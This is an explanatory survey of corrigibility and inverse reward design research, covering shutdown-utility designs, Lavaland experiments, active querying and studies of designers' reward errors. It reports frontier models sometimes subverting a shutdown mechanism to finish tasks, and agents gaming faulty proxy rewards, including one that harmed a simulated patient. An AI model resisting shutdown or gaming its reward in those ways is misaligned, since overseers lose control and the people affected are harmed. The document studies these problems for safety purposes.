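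In a single round, this design guarantees that the assistant waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working, however unreliable the human is and whatever either of them knows. The assistant would wait in the file-deletion game even when it had legacy code. However, an assistant that says nothing, or misleads the user with carefully chosen true statements, also scores 1 for truthfulness. Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still be harmful on average, and relies on Carey and Everitt's conditions to rule this out.

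A sign error in the deference score would defeat the design. But a programmer can check a rule with a few cases much more easily than a model of everything a person values. If the assistant has to learn its scores from data, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their largest error across all possible situations. Training on examples doesn't normally limit the worst error, though Nayebi describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning.

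The theorem for many steps is much more restrictive. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the assistant could score in one step, where γ is the discount factor. The weights make the smallest margin less than a quarter of that total, so γ has to be below 1/9. Each step then counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, so the assistant hardly plans ahead. The formula for net benefit over many steps guarantees a benefit only if every safe step achieves the highest possible task value and the assistant makes no errors.

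Benavoli and colleagues rank shutdown above the task without using weights. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

A large bonus for obeying a shutdown command may not be enough to make an assistant obey. If the bonus is 15 and each task is worth 10, the assistant gains nothing by blocking the command so that it can finish one task, but it does gain if it can finish three. A bigger bonus only raises the number of tasks that would make blocking worthwhile. An infinite bonus would leave the assistant unable to choose between tasks, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

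Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, under which the assistant first compares how well its options comply with the human's command and considers the tasks only if there is a tie. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of gains on the tasks can add up to a gain in compliance. The compliance level has to depend on the command, so that the assistant prefers to be off if the human has ordered a shutdown and to stay on if she hasn't. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this rule in, because an assistant that learned it from people's choices might miss the dependence. For instance, if the data didn't record the command, the assistant would learn to prefer whichever state, on or off, people had chosen more often.

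With this ranking, the assistant neither blocks a shutdown command nor shuts down without one, however much its tasks are worth. But the human in the model gives or withholds the command before the assistant acts, so the result doesn't cover an assistant that stops her from giving it. The model also treats compliance as certain. If an action only changed the chance that a future command would get through, an assistant with a strict ranking would sacrifice any amount of useful work to improve that chance slightly. Benavoli and colleagues see this difficulty in a rule such as "do not kill", which might stop a robot from driving at all because any trip could end in a fatal accident. They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

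The proposal to let people say that two options are incomparable has a weaker guarantee. If the human is rational, no alternative is better than deferring once all her conflicting aims are taken into account. But acting at once may be incomparable with deferring, and then the theory doesn't determine which the assistant should choose.

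## Inverse reward design and the lava experiment

Carey's faulty assistant took its reward function as the truth, including a plus sign that a programmer had typed by mistake. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a machine should instead treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. When θ is 0, the risky plan has the same value with a plus sign as with a minus sign. If the programmer had tested the assistant only in such cases, a machine using inverse reward design (IRD) would have considered both signs possible, because either would have passed the tests.

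### What the designer had in mind

Engineers usually write reward functions by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the robot behaves well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that this guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the IRD paper, gave the example of a company that makes household robots. The company builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms, and its engineers tune the reward until the robots tidy all of them properly. A real home may contain something the warehouse lacked, and the reward function will still give it a value that nobody has checked. An earlier abstract by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describes a car that drives too fast on snow because its designers thought only of clean roads.

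IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it produces better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. A robot that knows the training environment can then work out which parts of the proxy to trust. On maps without lava, a reward that penalizes lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore treat both as equally good explanations of the proxy, even though the proxy itself ignores lava.

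People interpret each other's instructions in much the same way. If someone says "throw out whatever is on the kitchen table" while thinking of last night's pizza boxes, a sensible helper considers what the speaker had in mind and doesn't throw out the passport a guest has since left there.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh and colleagues had formulated the reward design problem in 2010. It has four parts:

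- r*, the true reward
- M̃, a world model, which is an MDP without a reward function and represents the environment the designer expects
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards she can choose from
- π(ξ | r̃, M̃), an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot follows each trajectory ξ when it has the proxy r̃

A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. The designer's task is to choose the proxy with which the robot earns the most true reward in M̃. Singh and colleagues were interested in robots with limited abilities, for which the best proxy may differ from the true reward even if the designer makes no mistakes. For instance, a robot that plans only a few steps ahead may need a small reward for getting closer to its target. In IRD, the designer has limited abilities instead.

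In the inverse problem, the robot knows M̃, R̃, the agent model and the proxy the designer chose. It has to infer which of a set of possible true rewards she was trying to express. This is an assistance game with two turns, in which the designer sees the training environment and writes a proxy, then the robot acts in a new environment she did not know about.

Unlike IRL, which infers a reward from behaviour, IRD infers one from another reward. A written reward can convey things that a demonstration can't. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that nobody could directly control all the motors of a seven-joint robot arm, so people who "demonstrate" a movement give the arm a series of points to pass through. Those points are already a kind of proxy reward.

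### Inferring the true reward

The paper uses linear rewards. Each trajectory has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the trajectory's total reward is w · φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the proxy's weights, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the average features of the trajectories that the proxy produces in training. The designer is Boltzmann-rational:

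P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

The exponent is β times the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces. A higher β means a better designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, with φ̃ computed separately for each proxy.

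Suppose the training world has two routes to the target. One crosses three dirt cells and one grass cell, and the other crosses six dirt cells. Each dirt cell gives a reward of −1. Each grass cell gives either −1 or −5, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. Half of the available proxies send the robot over the grass, and the other half send it around. The designer has β = 1 and writes a proxy that sends the robot around.

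Going round is worth −6 whatever grass costs. Crossing the grass is worth −4 if grass costs 1 and −8 if it costs 5. A designer for whom grass costs 5 would therefore choose a proxy that goes round with probability

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 88%

and a designer for whom it costs 1 would do so 12% of the time. The robot's probability that grass costs 5 rises from 50% to 88%. The cost of lava appears nowhere in this calculation, because neither route crosses any. Its posterior is the same as its prior, whatever number the designer wrote for it.

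The numerator is e⁻⁶ for both possible costs because the robot's route has no grass on it, so all the information about grass comes from the denominator, Z̃. Z̃ measures how good the alternatives were. Going round the grass is stronger evidence that grass is costly when a short cut across it was available.

Z̃ is very hard to compute in larger problems. Ten weights with ten possible settings each give ten billion proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved with that proxy. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies. Z̃ also depends on w, so it does not cancel out when the robot compares possible true rewards. Bayes' rule requires a second sum, over all the possible true rewards, to make the posterior add up to one. Statisticians call a problem with both kinds of sum doubly intractable. Mindermann and colleagues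 explain that the second sum requires no additional planning, so most of the difficulty lies in the sum over proxies.

### Two approximations

One solution is to replace the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot draws N sets of weights, plans with each of them in the training world and records the resulting features φᵢ. To evaluate a possible true reward w, it also plans with w itself and records the features φ_w. The approximate sum is

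Ẑ(w) = exp(β · w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β · w · φᵢ)

The researchers found that including φ_w helped. Hadfield-Menell suggests this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the behaviour that is optimal for w has the highest score under w. Suppose the sample in the grass example contained a single proxy, which led the robot to go round the grass. Without the extra term, the sum would be e⁻⁶ for both costs of grass, so the robot would learn nothing. With it, the robot would give the higher cost a probability of 81%, close to the correct 88%.

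The other approximation compares the proxy's behaviour with every possible trajectory instead of with the behaviour of every possible proxy:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot plans with the proxy in the training world, records the average features of the resulting behavior, and then acts as if a person had given it β demonstrations with those features. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper called this interpretation a "pleasant surprise".

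Both approximations, like the exact formula, use only the behaviour the proxy produced in training. If the engineer had deliberately given lava a weight of −10 but had no lava on her training map, the robot would therefore ignore that weight. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that a designer who notices such a gap should ideally add the missing thing to the training environment.

### Going round the lava

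The posterior describes what the robot is unsure about, but it doesn't determine what to do. Suppose the robot can reach its target by a straight route of four dirt cells and one lava cell, or by a detour of eight dirt cells. Dirt costs 1 per cell. Training had no lava, so the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The two routes are then worth:

| Lava weight | Straight route | Detour |
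|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward crosses the lava, just as it would if it took literally a proxy with a lava weight of 0, while a robot that compares the worst cases goes around. Compared with crossing, the detour gains 6 points if lava is as bad as in the worst case, but loses 4 if lava is harmless and 14 if it is good. With these odds, the cautious robot loses 4 points on average.

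Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why a robot should give up expected reward in this way. Hadfield-Menell replied that the problem is the researchers' bell-shaped prior, which makes an unknown terrain as likely to be wonderful as terrible. For all the robot knows, the lava is a magic carpet that will take it straight to the gold. Filan objected that this robot is unsure how the world works, not what people want. He suggested imagining that the robot can drive through lava unharmed but is then too hot for anyone to touch.

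A prior that allowed for disasters would make the average-reward robot cautious too. If lava had a 10% chance of a weight of −100 and was otherwise harmless, the straight route would be worth −14 on average, and the robot would take the detour. But the prior has to lean toward harm, because equally likely weights of −1,000 and +1,000 would cancel out and the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell defends risk aversion as a way to allow for catastrophes without specifying how likely each one is.

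The worst-case robot still depends on the prior, because the range of possible weights determines how long a detour it will take to avoid unfamiliar terrain. With a worst weight of −10, it accepts detours of up to 13 cells, and with a worst weight of −100, up to 103. In practice, the robot compares routes using a random sample of reward functions from the posterior, so its caution also depends on the sample size. The lowest of nine values falls on average at the 10th percentile, and the lowest of 99 at the 1st.

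The robot can apply the worst case to a whole route, using the single reward function under which that route does worst, or to each cell separately, using the worst reward function for that cell. Suppose the sample contains two reward functions. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other reverses these values. A route with four dirt cells at −1 each, one lava cell and one ice cell is worth −4 under either function, so a robot that scores whole routes prefers it to the detour. A robot that scores each cell separately assumes −10 for both the lava and the ice, so it scores the route at −24 and takes the detour.

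Judging each cell separately guards against a combination of bad terrains that no single reward function contains, but it worked much better in the researchers' tests than judging whole routes. The researchers attributed this to their limited sample of reward functions. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each of ten sampled reward functions has an even chance of rating each terrain as bad. There is a 73% chance that none of the ten rates all five as bad, so a robot that judges whole routes would probably overlook that possibility. The chance that every terrain has at least one bad rating is over 99%.

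### Choosing a reference point

All three reward functions in the route example subtracted 1 for dirt, which made their totals comparable. Reward functions from an IRD posterior generally lack a common scale. Adding the same constant to the value of every trajectory doesn't change anyone's choices, so the designer's behavior can't reveal the constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features in the training world by a fixed amount, which adds a constant to each reward function, doesn't change the posterior.

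These constants don't affect a robot that maximizes average reward, because they raise or lower all its options equally. But they can change the choice of a robot that maximizes worst-case reward, even though the difference between the paths under each reward function stays the same. Suppose the left path is better than the right path by 10 points under reward function A and worse by 1 point under reward function B. If both functions assign 0 to the right path, the left path is worth 10 or −1, and the robot goes right to avoid the −1. If both assign 0 to the left path, the right path is worth −10 or 1, and the robot goes left to avoid the −10.

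Hadfield-Menell ran into this problem with his own planner. He told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The method that sampled reward functions had let their constants drift at random, so the reward function that looked worst was often the one with the lowest constant.

The solution is to choose something that all the reward functions must value equally. The robot subtracts its value cᵢ under each sampled reward function wᵢ, and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst case:

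max over ξ of minᵢ (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

The researchers tried three reference points. If the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot tries to find a route like the ones it would have taken during training. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available in the new world, so a good route is one that ranks well under every reward function.

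The choice of reference point therefore determines what the robot does when it doesn't know what to do. The robot can't infer the reference point from the proxy, so the designer has to choose it. Filan worried that machines that guess what people mean would be hard to predict. He contrasted a text editor, which does exactly what he types, with Google, which tries to be helpful. Hadfield-Menell answered that complex systems that take their objectives literally are often "predictably bad", and that designers can use the reference point to specify predictable behaviour for unfamiliar situations.

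The training behaviour worked best as a reference point in the researchers' tests. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, and they expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. Before the main experiment, they compared all six combinations of planning method and reference point on two of the problem types it would include. The main results for those two types therefore come from a planner they had picked because it did well on them.

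### Four versions of Lavaland

The experiments take place in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves up, down, left or right. The true reward favours reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that optimised its proxy reward as if it were the true reward with two cautious robots, one for each approximation of the posterior. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

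In the side-effects version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. No lava appeared in training, so any lava weight fits the designer's choice equally well. The cautious robot avoids the lava because some of those weights are very low.

In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors, each with separate features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree in training, but at test time lava looks like a target to one and like grass to the other. If the proxy relies only on the sensor that mistakes lava for a target, the literal robot may head for the lava. But the training data determine only the sum of the two sensors' weights. If a target has a value of 10, weights of 10 and 0 fit the evidence as well as 0 and 10, or −5 and 15. These weights give different values wherever the sensors disagree, but they all give a real target a value of 10. The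 cautious robot therefore goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

These versions are unrealistic because they supply features that distinguish the new terrain from the old. In the other two, the robot sees only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer wants to give a target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and does not think of lava. In the raw-observations version, she fits a linear reward to the 50 numbers using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the classifier version, she trains a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns her rewards to the labels.

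The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one, even when no feature identified it. With raw observations, the results were similar to those of the simpler versions. Some reward functions that fit the training behaviour also happen to assign a low value to the numbers typical of lava, and planning for the worst case makes the robot act on those functions. The paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presents the rates only as a bar chart. A reviewer asked what the error bars meant, but the published version does not explain them.

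All the robots did worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If it mistook a lava cell for a target 10% of the time, a map with five lava cells would have a 41% chance of containing at least one false target that could attract the literal robot. The cautious robots had a different problem, because they searched for linear rewards over the 50 numbers, while the designer's reward depended on labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. They had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour at all before they could find out how many others did too.

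The measure in these experiments counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how much useful work the cautious robots gave up. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), an independent project on a 12 × 12 grid, measured the reward. While the true reward was still uncertain, its cautious planner did worse than the ordinary one, though its results varied less. When new features kept appearing, its variance was about half the ordinary planner's.

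Some other methods of avoiding side effects penalize a robot for making changes that it can't undo. As Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan, such a robot would avoid lava if driving into it were irreversible, but not merely because the designer had left lava out of the reward. An IRD robot, by contrast, avoids lava because nobody tested the reward on it, and would do something irreversible if it had looked fine in training.

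### What the model requires

IRD can protect the robot only if its set of possible rewards includes the true one or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, an equal mixture of red and green. Under a linear reward, the target is then worth as much as grass and lava together, so any reward that prefers the target to grass must give lava a positive value. Every reward the robot considers plausible would favour lava, and even the worst-case planner would drive into it. A nonlinear reward would solve the problem but make inference harder. One reviewer asked what designers should do about the prior in general, and the published paper doesn't answer this.

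The robot also needs to know what its training environment contained. If its records wrongly included lava, it would treat the engineer's arbitrary lava weight as one she had checked. The model also doesn't account for why she chose that environment. Designers tend to choose test conditions they think matter, so a warehouse full of stairs and pets is evidence that the company cares about them.

IRD assumes that the designer errs at random, but real designers may repeatedly overlook the same thing. If the engineers in the warehouse never notice that their robot scratches the floor, the robot will infer from its own scratching that scratches don't matter much. A higher β makes it more confident in that inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study biased designers and to run experiments with people. In the 2017 experiments, a computer supplied the proxies. A reviewer who otherwise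 praised the paper wanted to see the method used on a real problem with a reward from a human.

Even a perfect designer conveys only part of what she wants. Mindermann and colleagues imagine a customer, Alice, who likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her assistant's reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a nonstop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. IRD correctly infers that the $7 flight was the best available, but not how Alice would rank the others. A worst-case planner would avoid overnight flights without knowing what that was worth to her. If it still considered a penalty of $50 possible, it might spend $49 to spare her an inconvenience she would pay only $3 to avoid.

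The method is computationally limited to small problems because both approximations require solving planning problems explicitly during inference. The researchers hoped that approximate planners would eventually remove this limit.

A faster planner would still avoid anything new. A robot that avoids lava because its designer never mentioned it will also avoid a giant pot of gold that she never mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask her follow-up questions to tell the two apart.

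## Asking designers for more than one reward

A single proxy reward gives a robot little evidence about anything its designer overlooked. Researchers have therefore extended inverse reward design to collect more evidence from her. She might write a separate reward for each training environment, choose among candidate rewards, or revise her reward after seeing it fail in a new environment.

### One reward per environment

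Engineers usually look for one reward that works in every environment they test. All eight research groups that described their reward design process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) point out that this can be frustrating, because correcting the robot's behaviour in one environment may spoil it in another. They let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and the system infers a common one.

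Suppose a robot works in two yards. In both, it can reach its target by crossing three dirt cells and one grass cell. Going around the grass takes five dirt cells in the first yard and nine in the second. The penalty for a dirt cell is 1, and the designer considers a grass cell four times as bad, so she wants the robot to go around in the first yard and cross the grass in the second. A single reward produces both routes only if its grass penalty is between 2 and 6. If she writes a separate reward for each yard, any grass penalty above 2 works in the first and any below 6 works in the second, so she could choose 10 and 1.

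These numbers contradict each other, but both produce the behaviour she wants. The system treats each proxy as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the IRD likelihoods:

P(w* = w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Here w̃ᵢ is the proxy for training environment M̃ᵢ. Suppose the robot initially considers grass costs of 1, 4 and 7 equally likely, the designer has β = 1, and half of the proxies available in each yard lead across the grass. The calculation is then:

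| True cost of grass | Chance of a proxy that goes round in yard 1 | Chance of a proxy that crosses in yard 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 99% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 59% |
| 7 | 99% | 27% | 20% |

The designer never wrote the number 4, but the robot now considers it the most likely cost.

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the proxies are independent given the true reward. For example, given the true penalty for grass, a mistake in the first yard's proxy must not make a similar mistake in the second's more likely. This is a strong assumption when one person writes both rewards in one sitting.

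Ratner and colleagues wanted to make rewards easier to write, not to make robots cautious, so their robot plans for the average reward in the posterior. It would not avoid lava just because lava was new.

### Tests in grid worlds and on a robot arm

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant moved sliders that set the value of each terrain until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. They did this for five maps separately and then for all five at once. The researchers then measured the robot's regret, or lost reward, on 100 new maps.

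Separate design took significantly less time than joint design and led to lower regret. Its average rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design. Everyone designed the separate rewards first, so any benefit from practice would have favoured joint design.

Another 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-joint arm, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. This time the researchers varied the order of the two methods. Separate design was again faster and easier, and it led to lower regret. Averaged over both studies, it reduced time by 51% and regret by 70%, and raised the ease rating by 85%.

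To check whether the lower regret came from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, the researchers also applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but separate design still did significantly better.

However, participants reproduced a path that the researchers had computed from a hidden reward, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. Having that reward let the researchers measure regret, but real designers often have to work out what good behaviour looks like while tuning the reward.

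Three follow-up experiments on grids, with 80 participants each, examined when separate design helps. On average it saved 26% of the time and 44% of the regret, less than in the main studies. The advantage depended on three properties of the maps:

- **How many rewards worked on each map.** Separate design helped most when many rewards worked on each map. When few did, tuning even one map was difficult, and the reduction in regret was no longer significant.
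- **How many terrains each map contained.** Separate design did better when each map had three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method. With all five, participants had to set every weight on every map.
- **How many maps there were.** Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. It still led to lower regret and people still found it easier.

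An engineer with thousands of test environments would therefore need some way to choose a few of them.

### Choosing the most informative question

Writing more proxies doesn't help if they all convey the same thing. Suppose Alice, the flight customer, again counts a layover as $5 and an overnight flight as $3, and her assistant's training environment contains three flights:

| Price | Layover | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
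|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | No | Yes | $10 |
| $6 | Yes | Yes | $14 |
| $8 | Yes | No | $13 |

Ordinary IRD learns only that the $7 flight is best. Her ranking of the other two would reveal more about how much she dislikes flying overnight.

In the active version of IRD that Mindermann and colleagues propose, the system asks Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One depends only on price, so the $6 flight scores highest. The other also subtracts $5 for an overnight flight, so the $8 flight scores highest. Alice wants neither flight but dislikes the $8 one less, so she chooses the second reward. The system can infer that she would probably pay more than the $2 price difference to avoid flying overnight.

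The system picks the query with the highest expected information about the true reward:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome that is certain. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if her true reward were known, because she sometimes makes mistakes.

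Suppose the system considers overnight penalties of $1 and $3 equally likely, and Alice has β = 1. With a penalty of $1, she prefers the $6 flight by one dollar and chooses the reward that selects it 73% of the time. With a penalty of $3, she chooses the reward that selects the $8 flight 73% of the time. Before she answers, both choices are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.84 bits, so the query provides 0.16 bits on average. If both rewards selected the same flight, her answer would be just as hard to predict, but both terms would be 1 bit, so the query would provide no information.

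Small queries also avoid the original method's enormous sum over proxies, because the designer can choose only from the rewards in the query. Finding the best query is still hard, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues build the query one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In their tests, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries.

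The experiments compared active and ordinary IRD on a flight-booking task with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a navigation task with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Even with small queries chosen at random, active IRD had lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers. Ordinary IRD learned more from the first answer, but later answers added little new information about the best behaviour. Choosing queries for their expected information reduced regret much further and often recovered the true reward completely.

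A question that offers many rewards may be hard to answer, so the researchers also tried asking the designer to adjust one to three weights while the system fixed the others. This worked well even when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the questions covered only simple linear rewards. But if the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was also linear, it became confident and still did badly in new environments.

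*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes asking questions that help to identify the best policy, because learning more about the reward is not always useful. For example, if a $30 penalty is enough to stop Alice from ever booking an overnight flight, the system has no reason to find out whether the penalty is really $50.

In all of Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, a computer simulated the designer, making random errors of exactly the kind and rate that the system assumed. The results therefore show how much information the queries could provide, but they don't measure how accurately people would answer them.

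### Showing the designer new situations

Even well-chosen questions about a training environment can't reveal what a designer thinks of lava if the environment has none. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system propose new environments as well. It computes a posterior from the proxies the designer has given so far, looks for an environment in which a new proxy would be especially informative, and asks her to revise her reward for it.

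They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Earlier versions of the reward had often already dealt with the problems on crowded roads, even though those roads look difficult. One environment the method proposed was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the simulated car crashed.

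He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused the fewest violations on new roads. Some of the behaviour that experts rated worst, such as narrowly missing another car, involved no violation, so an automatic search for violations would have missed it.

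This is the strongest test of these methods with people who design robots, although the driving task was simple. The method also depends on a large collection of possible environments. If the engineers' simulator can't produce lava, the system can't propose an environment that contains it. Because the car plans for the average reward, it has no special protection against anything the simulator leaves out. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* combines batches of questions with cautious planning to address this.

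### What experts get wrong

IRD assumes that designers err at random. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small grid world. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm and set four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

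Of the 30 rewards, 25 specified the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The experts had trained agents in several layouts and still missed problems that appeared in other layouts. Booth and colleagues see this as support for treating a written reward as evidence rather than as a complete specification.

But the mistakes followed a pattern. Most of the experts (83%) judged each state by itself and gave little thought to how rewards add up. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step and never eating.

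IRD considers only the behaviour that a proxy produces, so it would treat the endless drinking as evidence of what the expert wanted. The reward values are more informative in this case, because the expert gave the highest value to being neither hungry nor thirsty. A human model that allowed for this way of assigning rewards could use those values. Booth and colleagues suggest extending IRD to account for such systematic errors.

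The habit also makes it doubtful that a designer's errors are independent, because it could affect every reward a person writes. Suppose each of five proxies multiplies the odds that the robot should avoid grass by 7.4. If the errors are independent, the five proxies together multiply the odds by about 22,000. But if all five repeat one misconception, they provide no more evidence than one proxy, and a robot that assumes independence becomes far too confident. Ratner and colleagues' results suggest that separate design can work well despite some dependence, but showing participants the right path probably prevented many shared mistakes.

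Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, examine what to do when two sources of evidence conflict because the system has misinterpreted at least one of them. Instead of multiplying the likelihoods, their method falls back on a broader range of possible rewards, which makes the system more cautious but leaves it with less information. This helps when the sources disagree, but if a designer makes the same mistake every time, her proxies agree and there is no conflict to detect.

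Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward works depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. In one test, the same reward led to an average score of about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier written a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. IRD has to reproduce the behaviour the designer saw in training, so its conclusions may be wrong if its algorithm or settings differ from the designer's.

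### Whether choosing is easier than writing

Active IRD relies on people being better at choosing among rewards than at writing them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the same hunger-and-thirst task. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they were shown a score for how well each reward matched an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, they were right at least 93% of the time.

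The participants without the score saw the formulas and the ranked examples, but not the behaviour each reward would produce. Mindermann and colleagues intend designers to see that behaviour, which should make the choice easier. The 65% figure is therefore a reason not to ask people to compare formulas, but it doesn't estimate how well they would answer queries in active IRD.

The same kind of score also helped people write rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The lander reached its pad 63% of the time with rewards from the six who saw the score, and 20% with rewards from the other five. The standard error in the unaided group was also 20 percentage points, which implies that nearly all its successes came from one person's reward. Participants who saw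 the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Errors are particularly harmful to methods that rule out rewards completely. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) choose each question so that the answer eliminates about half of the remaining possible weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights, but a single wrong answer permanently excludes the true ones. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 answers right. IRD's posterior only lowers the probability of rewards that fit an answer badly, so later answers can correct a mistake.

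Language models can now write much of a reward function, but their work also needs checking. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that giving a model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced a reward no better aligned than giving it no description. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a robot with it and revises it after seeing the results. In one case, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

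Two of the researchers rated videos of these robots. Their judgments of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation, but only 0.36 for care tasks. Contact force is hard to see on video. IRD assumes that a designer can tell which behaviour is better, so a designer who approved the scratching robot from its video would give the system misleading evidence, even if she chose carefully.

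## Correcting a faulty reward in simulated traffic, pandemics and language models

Inverse reward design requires calculating how a robot would behave under many different rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, where the agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error, each calculation may require training a new network. Three recent methods for deep reinforcement learning also treat the given reward as only a proxy, but none of them infers the true reward from the designer's choice of proxy.

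Two of the three share a set of test simulations that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used in 2022 to study reward hacking:

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Rewards low treatment costs, not good health | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
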